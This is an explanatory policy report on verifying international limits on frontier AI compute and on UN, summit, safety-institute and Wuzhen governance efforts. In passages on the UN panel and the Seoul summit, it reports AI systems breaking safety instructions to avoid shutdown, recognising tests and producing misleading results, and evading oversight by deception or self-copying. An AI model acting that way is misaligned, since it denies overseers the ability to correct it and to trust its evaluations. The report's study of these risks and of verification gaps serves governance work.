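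Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific data centres, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more work. These may be scattered among many owners, but about a thousand of them in one place could reach MIRI's limit in a month. The problem will remain as factories add millions of registered chips, because the number of unaccounted-for chips matters more than their share of the total.

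A register of chips would show how much computing power each country has and where that power could be attacked. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker and colleagues also consider the location of chips much less sensitive than the models running on them.

Export controls offer a way to try these methods before any treaty exists. Ansari observes that American controls depend on officials knowing who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no means of finding out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States develop the missing checks for its own enforcement and later adapt them to international agreements. The engineering lessons would carry over, but China might not trust tools first built to keep chips away from it.

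### Satellite images and power use

Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, which analysts can recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one public analysis.

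A site of that size could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days, so satellite images alone would not be enough to enforce it. They would be much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷, which the same site would take eight years to reach.

Electricity records provide a second clue, because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some chemical plants. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the search extends to smaller ones. One estimate puts the world's data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It puts those above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which is probably too many to visit.

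Satellite imaging requires no permission and reveals little that governments cannot already photograph. Getting electricity records usually requires the cooperation of the utility, and therefore of the country under suspicion. Both methods already work for large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Verifying compliance also requires determining what the chips at known sites are doing.

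### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check them against the register, and install cameras and seals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies on-site inspection as established but invasive. Remote video is almost as well established and is invasive mainly during setup.

Switched-off chips are the easiest to verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten, like MIRI's draft, treat a shutdown as the fallback. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, because remote checks cannot cover chips whose location is unknown and owners could decline to install the software the checks require.

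Inspectors who only look at the racks cannot tell whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. They would need measurements, code or data, which could expose a company's most valuable secrets. The visit could also reveal a building's layout and security. In nuclear arms control, officials from the host country stay with the inspectors throughout. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that opening them to inspectors later would pose less of a security risk. Governments could start doing that before there is a treaty.

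### Checks built into the chip

Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result without showing the data to either side. A future version could certify that a particular model came from particular code and training data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The H100 chip also has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari thinks they would offer the weakest protection against a hostile owner.

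On-chip checks could reveal more than any other method while exposing very little, but both governments would have to trust the chips. American inspectors would rely on chips designed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors on chips designed by Nvidia. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that large companies built into their hardware, and some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

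A tamper-resistant counter designed for treaties is further away. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain it. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that period, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of at least 400. Negotiators who want on-chip counters to enforce limits close to today's would therefore need other ways to keep those limits meaningful until enough chips have the counters.

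### Checking what a cluster has computed

Inspectors could check a training run with separate equipment, so that they would not have to trust the AI chips. The developer declares the run and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of its code, data and saved results without revealing them. The inspectors choose parts of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them. If the new results roughly match the saved ones, and the saved ones match the commitment, the developer probably did what it declared. Inspectors would need more tests to catch invented results, and researchers have not yet worked out a complete set.

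This can confirm a declared run, but it does not rule out an undeclared one on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors would estimate the cluster's total work, for example from its power use, and subtract everything the developer declared. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. An error of 10 per cent would be 10²⁴ operations, equal to MIRI's entire limit. Baker and colleagues accept that such measurements suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. A busy data centre full of permitted work may therefore be harder to police under a low limit than one the treaty has shut down.

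Inspectors could also record the data passing between chips. The most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic where the cluster connects to the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence for later checks, but the method does not address undeclared clusters.

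A cruder test uses software to guess from power and network measurements whether a cluster is training AI. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the owners in those trials were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who wants to mislead it.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some separate devices in as little as several months of focused work, partly because older factories could make them while both governments watch. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Harack and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much a full system for recording network traffic would cost or how long it would take. Several months therefore looks plausible for a pilot, but not for covering every large data centre in two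 countries.

### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative note that a verification method might be acceptable for road-traffic data but not for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Frontier models are more like the formula because they are expensive to create and easy to copy. Military uses of AI are even more sensitive. Giving inspectors more access makes an inspection more convincing, but it also increases the damage a spy among them could do.

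Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre that both governments would help build and guard. A developer would send in its code, data and model in encrypted form, and the other government would send in its tests. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, would come out. The tests could stay secret so developers could not prepare for them, and the developer's government could confirm that nothing longer than the result had left the building. Harack again argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets.

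That remains a prediction. Harack and colleagues include even a realistic plan for such a data centre in their list of remaining research. The governments would also have to agree on where to put it, and whichever country housed it could close the site in a crisis.

A one-word result would also let a rival learn from a "pass" that a training run was legal without learning how good the model was. This could discourage risk-taking, since teams in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues took more risks when they knew how capable they were. However, a "fail" would be harder to use, because the accused government could blame the test and its accuser would have no evidence to show other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to unclear results in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating further or demanding a temporary pause.

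### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret partly because so many people work on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built the data centres or supplied the parts. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially check their employer's declarations. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person and could receive money for reporting violations. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies.

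These methods need little new technology, so states could introduce them sooner than the hardware. An agreed list of narrow questions would limit what employees disclosed, though they might still reveal trade secrets by accident. Nobody knows how reliable the methods would be, because that depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are. A dependable lie detector would help, but none exists, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. AI may also take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

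Intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. Smaller countries would have to rely on larger ones for this intelligence, and a government that must protect its sources may struggle to convince others. These problems would matter less between the United States and China, since each has its own agencies.

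### What these methods leave uncovered

Developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites, which makes satellite images and visits to large data centres less useful. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon work almost as well as training in one place, so they want rules that cover small data centres too. Registers and whistleblowers would still help, because training across many sites still requires chips and staff. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. The most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. A treaty that covered them would have to regulate equipment people buy to play games.

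Limits on training also do little to restrict inference, which means running a finished model. Some recent models perform better when they do more computing on each question, so a developer can make them more capable without another large training run. Scher and colleagues say that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive checks. Inspectors might be able to verify inference that occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues do not claim that inspectors could do the same for small-scale use, and they are unsure whether a frontier model must run on a large scale to be dangerous.

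Post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model, needs much less computing power than building one from scratch. MIRI's proposal would limit post-training to 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips would reach in three days. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a numerical limit on post-training. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, so someone would have to test the model before and after each change.

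Small-scale research is the hardest to verify. A team can test a new training method on a few chips, too few for any of the hardware methods to detect, and if it works, every limit based on computing power becomes weaker. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their scheme and see some benefit in doing so, because it limits how far governments can intrude. A treaty that restricts research, as MIRI's draft does, would give up that benefit.

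## United Nations bodies and the AI summits

No international body has both the staff and the authority to inspect AI data centres. Since 2023 governments have set up bodies that assess evidence, hold discussions or compare ways of testing AI models. The UN Security Council could do more, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

| Body | What it does | ASI or loss of control on its agenda? | Powers |
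|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence | Loss of control, yes; ASI, barely | Advises |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses evidence | Loss of control, yes | Advises |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings UN members together to talk | Only within the broad theme of safe AI | Cannot bind or inspect |
| UN Security Council | Deals with threats to peace | Speakers have raised loss of control | Can bind states and order inspections, subject to veto |
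| AI summits | Produce declarations and company pledges | Central in 2023, marginal by 2026 | Cannot bind or inspect |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Compares testing methods | Some members test for warning signs | Cannot bind; most members test models only if developers agree |

### Why the UN has no AI agency

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up an advisory body on the international governance of AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including declarations from the G7 and the first two AI summits. Seven rich countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, had joined none. The body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and a small AI office close to the secretary-general, along with money and training for poorer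 countries.

The advisers also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Some of the people they consulted expected enormous benefits from AI and others feared human extinction, and the advisers could not tell which was more likely. They thought states might later need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

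It is hard to know when that moment has come. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make major decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The danger of nuclear weapons was already obvious when President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's charter took effect more than three and a half years later. If states wait for equally clear evidence about ASI, they may not have that long to set up an agency. But an agency founded in 2024 would have had no agreed standard to enforce and few reliable ways to inspect.

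The General Assembly adopted the two lighter proposals by consensus on 26 August 2025. Resolution 79/325 created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but limited both to the non-military domain. Neither body could therefore deal with a military ASI project, a gap they share with the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

### Two scientific assessments

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

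In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the United States had let the resolution creating it pass by consensus six months earlier. That month, Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. The panel can advise governments but has no power over developers.

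In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The panel warns that loss of control becomes more likely as AI helps to build its successors, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. The report includes superintelligence in a list of terms people have used for AI, but has no section on it.

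Laboratory tests show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether a much more capable system would share it. The panel therefore gives governments good reason to study loss of control, but not an estimate of its probability. It says that rapid international action on shared standards could help prevent a race to the bottom. It proposes no specific policies because, Brookings reports, its co-chairs thought that recommendations would politicise its scientific work. The panel plans shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. It may add other subjects, but so far the list does not include loss of control.

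Governments had already commissioned a similar assessment at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Bengio also chairs that assessment. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was the interim version, and the full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. According to the full report, experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but so harmful that it deserved attention.

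The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) judged that current systems could not yet cause such a loss of control, but that they were improving in the relevant abilities. The UK AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat. China supported the 2026 edition, and the contributors included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The United States backed the previous edition but not this one.

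Participants in a Brookings discussion saw the two assessments as a reason for growing agreement on AI risks, but the assessments are not independent. Bengio helped lead both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the other report, including on AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals. The agreement between the assessments is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been separate investigations. The UN panel has a broader membership and a mandate from the General Assembly, which may matter more to governments that had no part in the Bletchley process.

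### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports about 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. The United States took part only at working level. Its representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised AI adoption and economic growth, while the European Union warned against a race to the bottom.

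The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most of them lack chips, data and trained staff. A forum that gives every state an equal voice may therefore not prioritise ASI.

The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who identified four areas of emerging agreement. As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes them, they are:

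- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

None of the four mentions loss of control or ASI, although one of the main sessions covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Some participants in the Brookings discussion still valued the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found them abstract.

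The Dialogue also meets less often than the UN's advisers wanted. They proposed two meetings a year, at which states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The Assembly chose one, lasting up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The Geneva session ended nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, and the next is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, almost ten months after the disclosure, so the Dialogue could not have helped governments respond to it.

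The Dialogue's current mandate ends with that second session, while the panel's lasts three years. UN News (2026) quotes Guterres telling governments "do not wait", but they must first decide whether the Dialogue will continue after 2027.

### Proposals for artificial general intelligence

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of people who have led the Assembly, took up AGI directly in 2025. It has no power over the Assembly or its members. Its expert panel included Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Jerome Glenn, who chaired the panel, set out the proposals in his article for The Club of Rome. He wants the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and discuss four measures:

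- a global observatory to track AGI research and give early warnings
- an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI, with flexible protocols
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible

The observatory would be the easiest to start, because the scientific panel already reviews evidence about AI. It would need faster reporting and better access to developers to provide useful warnings. Certification, like the scheme of Trager and colleagues, would need an agreed definition of a safe system. The last two proposals are closely connected, since the convention or a later protocol could give an agency its powers.

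The panel asked only for a feasibility study, which makes the proposal easier for governments to accept but leaves open whether the agency would supervise AGI, build it or prevent it. Glenn treats loss of control as inevitable without regulation, a much stronger claim than either scientific assessment makes.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can make decisions that all UN members must carry out. After the Gulf War of 1991, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and set up a special commission to inspect Iraqi sites. The council could also order inspections of AI projects if it judged them a threat to international peace. But each of its five permanent members could veto the order, and these include the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. The council could therefore act more easily against a smaller country than against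 either of them.

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this time the heads of two leading AI developers gave the warnings themselves. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

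Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main global risks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports three suggestions from him: narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep pace with AI; and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. The third is the most relevant to ASI, because governments cannot agree on what counts as a dangerous result unless they use comparable tests. Even with common tests, a developer could continue after a bad result.

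Altman argued that the most important decisions should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone" and called for international cooperation. Delangue, by contrast, was mainly concerned about unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. He also warned against making decisions out of fear. All three executives had commercial interests in the outcome. Common standards could suit large developers that can afford to meet them, while Hugging Face depends on the open models that Delangue defended.

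Governments disagreed about international regulation of AI. Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. France wanted an international framework. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The news reports describe speeches but don't mention a vote.

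### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with extreme risk as their main subject. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named the difficulty of controlling AI as one source of danger. The British hosts persuaded the United States and China to sign. The declaration committed them to cooperate on understanding the risks, but not to stop or limit any project.

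| Summit | Main declaration | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 signatories | Signed | Signed | Signed |

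At the Seoul summit, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but ministers became more specific about loss of control. They discussed models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, and promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. A smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU adopted a separate declaration.

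Sixteen companies also voluntarily committed in Seoul to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. One was the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. The commitment covered development as well as release, so it could in principle have restrained an ASI project. Two years later, the UN panel found that developers still set their own thresholds, without standardised tests or outside verification.

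France used the Paris summit to promote investment, public-interest AI and lower energy use. The main statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI but contained none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and his government refused to sign. Britain also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. China and India were among those that signed.

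At the New Delhi summit, India concentrated on access and development. The United States, China and Britain signed the declaration, which supported secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary cooperation. Leading companies made new pledges to share information about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges would be useful for ordinary AI but would do little to control ASI. Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so its signature did not mean that it supported binding international rules.

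Discussion of extreme risk at the New Delhi summit took place mainly outside the declaration. At the safety session where Russell and Tallinn spoke, Tallinn said that more than 130,000 people had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to Digital Watch. Malaysia's digital minister described a new AI safety network for Southeast Asia, which he hoped would outlast changes of government. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to the rules for how far aircraft must stay behind an Airbus A380. Singapore tested the turbulence extensively before setting safe distances, and she expected useful AI rules to require similar work.

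More countries have joined as the declarations have moved away from extreme risk, but this does not prove that those countries reject safety measures. Many governments with other priorities also joined the summits, and the American position changed after Trump took office in January 2025. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and could bring loss of control back into the main talks, since each host has strongly influenced the agenda.

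### National AI safety institutes

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI. Ten members launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint exercises, including some on AI agents, to learn why the same model can produce different results in different laboratories. This work could support the common tests Amodei proposed. The British institute has also tested whether models have skills they would need to copy themselves without permission.

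The network has no authority over developers. Its American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Brookings. Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but rules out mandatory licences. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers within the EU. Under the AI Act it can demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers, but it cannot use these powers on behalf of the network.

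The network and some of its members have also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute a few months later. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name changes alone are not evidence that the tests changed, and the British institute still studies loss of control.

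China is not a member. In February 2025 several Chinese universities, laboratories and research groups launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It connects existing organisations and represents them abroad, but cannot require developers to submit their models for testing.

Some testing across borders is possible even without a common network. The American institute has downloaded DeepSeek's models and evaluated them on its own computers. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because the developers of those models do not release the files needed to run them.

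## The Wuzhen conference

China has held a yearly internet conference in Wuzhen, a canal town west of Shanghai, since 2014. One of its first aims was to win support for the Chinese government's view that each state should govern its own internet. AI now dominates the programme, and in November 2025 the conference's AI committee published a plan for a UN-centred system that could suspend dangerous research. The organiser, the World Internet Conference (WIC), has no power to carry out the plan.

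### Cyber sovereignty

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the province of Zhejiang hosted the first summit. On the last night, the hosts slid a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under guests' hotel room doors and asked for any changes by the next morning. The draft called on states to respect one another's "internet sovereignty". Some guests objected, and the hosts closed the summit without adopting it.

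At the second summit, in December 2015, Xi Jinping argued that the sovereign equality of states, a principle of the UN Charter, also applies online. In his view, each state could therefore choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and no state should seek "cyber hegemony" or interfere in another's affairs. He also wanted all states to have an equal part in making international rules. At the time, ICANN managed the internet's central address system under a US government contract that ended in 2016.

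This idea is known as cyber sovereignty. A UN group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States and China, had accepted part of it in 2013, when the group agreed that a state has jurisdiction over the network equipment on its territory. The dispute is about how much control this jurisdiction justifies. China blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites, and Amnesty International urged technology companies to reject Xi's position as an attack on free expression. Cyber sovereignty also gives governments the leading role, which they do not have in a multistakeholder body such as ICANN.

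Chinese scholars have since applied the principle to AI. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which 15 Chinese institutions issued in November 2024, lists respect for national sovereignty as its first principle, under which each country may choose how to develop and govern AI, and foreign suppliers should obey local law. The report also calls for an international AI governance body within the UN, but leaves military AI to separate talks.

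Sovereignty and international inspection are compatible as long as the inspected state has consented. China admits inspectors to its chemical plants because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an ASI agreement might require inspections that a suspected state would rather refuse, and a government that puts sovereignty first would probably want a veto like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

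### An international organisation without member states

For its first eight years the WIC was only an event. On 12 July 2022 it became an international organisation with its headquarters in Beijing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names six founders:

- GSMA, a London-based association of mobile phone operators
- CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks
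- the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain
- Alibaba
- Tencent
- Zhijiang Lab, a research institute backed by the province of Zhejiang

GSMA is the only founder from outside China. CNCERT and CNNIC both come under the Cyberspace Administration. Companies, research institutes, associations and individual experts can join, but none joins on behalf of a state, so the WIC is not an intergovernmental organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is closer to an industry association with strong government backing.

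The WIC's standard description of itself lists its founders but not its sources of funds, so it is hard to judge how far it depends on Chinese government money. Its political connection to the government is clearer, since its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, was once a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration, and China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the 2026 summit.

WIC reports and initiatives are not binding. Neither is the Bletchley Declaration, but it carries more political weight because governments signed it in their own names. A minister can attend the Wuzhen Summit without endorsing what the WIC publishes there, and WIC reports do not commit even China's government.

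### The committee on AI

The WIC took up generative AI in 2023, when one of its working groups published a report on developing the technology responsibly. At the 2024 summit, the WIC set up its first permanent branch, the Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reports that the committee has more than 190 members from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. Its chair, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhijiang Lab, so he has ties to two of the WIC's six founders.

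The committee has separate programmes for technical standards, industry, and safety and governance. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-lead the safety and governance programme. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a research programme on the long-term effects of AI at the University of Cambridge. They presented the safety and governance programme's main report at the Wuzhen Summit on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025).

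Chinese participants had a larger role in the report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues than its joint leadership suggests. The writing group came from Zeng's institutes, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the WIC's staff. Foreign experts, including the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, supplied material or comments. The companies that contributed included the Chinese developers of large AI models Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, but no American AI developer took part.

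### Four challenges

Zeng and colleagues think a global system for AI safety must solve four problems. It has to prepare for dangers nobody can predict, because AI can advance suddenly and rules take years to negotiate. It has to serve countries with very different needs, since rich states worry about security and competition while poorer ones mostly want access. It has to divide responsibility clearly among governments, companies, scientists and the public. And it has to survive rivalry between the major powers.

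They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that searches news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest in AI. They also put 2024 private AI investment at $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China. Both figures are a tenth of those in the Stanford index they cite, but the ratio between them, nearly 12 to one, is correct.

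Their argument about rivalry closely follows the Chinese government's. They blame export controls, "technological blockades" and rule-making by "small cliques" for weakening cooperation, and argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. American officials would answer that the controls protect national security. The disagreement matters for ASI because most proposals for a halt depend on controlling chips, and China is unlikely to accept such controls if it sees them as a continuation of American export policy.

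### Lessons from other treaties and agencies

Zeng and colleagues look for models in five fields. Nuclear safety combines inspections with technical help, and climate science has regular expert assessments of the evidence. World trade offers a way to settle disputes under agreed rules. Public health has a system for reporting outbreaks and coordinating emergency measures. Aviation and shipping have common technical standards, audits and accident investigations.

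They accept that none of these can simply be copied, because AI systems act with more autonomy, change faster and affect more sectors. But they say little about how the models have failed in their own fields. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. An AI tribunal could also stop functioning if one major power could block appointments.

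They also describe the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as linking its assessments to policy recommendations, but neither that panel nor the UN's AI panel prescribes policy. A body that recommended when to stop an AI project would therefore have to go further than either.

### Major global risks and an emergency brake

The passages closest to ASI concern "major global risks", which Zeng and colleagues say could threaten human survival. They expect these risks to grow as developers move towards AGI and "potential Superintelligence", because AI that can combine resources and carry out complex tasks in many fields could turn a local problem into a global one. Their civilian examples are failures of power grids, transport and finance. They also fear that people could lose control of autonomous weapons, which might cause governments to misread an attack, escalate a conflict or even endanger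 nuclear security.

Zeng and colleagues compare the world to a barrel that leaks at its shortest stave, because weak regulation in one country could expose all the others. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give a similar reason for eventually including every state in a safety protocol. Zeng and colleagues find three main weaknesses in existing arrangements. Too few countries take part in joint tests of frontier AI, dangerous technology can move to places with weaker rules, and no international body can quickly stop dangerous research.

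The proposed remedies begin with an international consensus on preventing AI from escaping human control. States would then monitor frontier models together, agree on rules for critical resources such as computing power, and set up a joint emergency response. In an emergency, they could act together by "suspending hazardous R&D", cutting off money and technology, or stopping a dangerous deployment.

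This emergency brake is the plan's only limit on development. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, which bans large training runs in advance, the WIC plan would let developers continue towards ASI until somebody identified a potentially catastrophic risk and states agreed to act. Zeng and colleagues do not define superintelligence, set a threshold for a dangerous model, or specify who could order a suspension or how long it would last.

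Their main model for the brake is the emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO). That committee only advises the WHO's director-general, who can declare an emergency and issue recommendations that states are free to ignore. It can also be slow. The Covid-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020 but could not agree, and it did not advise declaring an emergency until 30 January. In eight days, 100,000 AI chips running at the speed assumed earlier would perform almost 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 28 times the limit in MIRI's draft. An AI emergency committee would need binding power, which the WHO's lacks, and a way to decide within hours.

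### What the proposed system would do

The WIC report's appendix contains 25 proposals. Most of them fit Ho and colleagues' list of institutional functions if emergency response, a function from LawAI's review, is added to it.

| Function | Proposal by Zeng and colleagues | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Building expert consensus | Regular joint tests of frontier models and early warnings of new risks | Whether developers must give access |
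| Conducting safety research | Shared testing platforms, datasets and risk-assessment tools | Who would build and pay for them |
| Developing frontier AI | No joint laboratory | – |
| Widening access | Technology transfer, development funds, bonds and debt relief | How to keep dangerous technology out of the transfers |
| Setting standards and helping states apply them | Regular updates, mutual recognition of tests, long-term training | Which standards would apply to frontier AI |
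| Monitoring compliance | Public reviews of states and companies | Inspection rights and penalties |
| Controlling inputs | International rules for computing power, data, algorithms and chips | Limits on quantity or use |
| Responding to emergencies | Joint suspension of research, deployment or funding | Who decides, and on what evidence |

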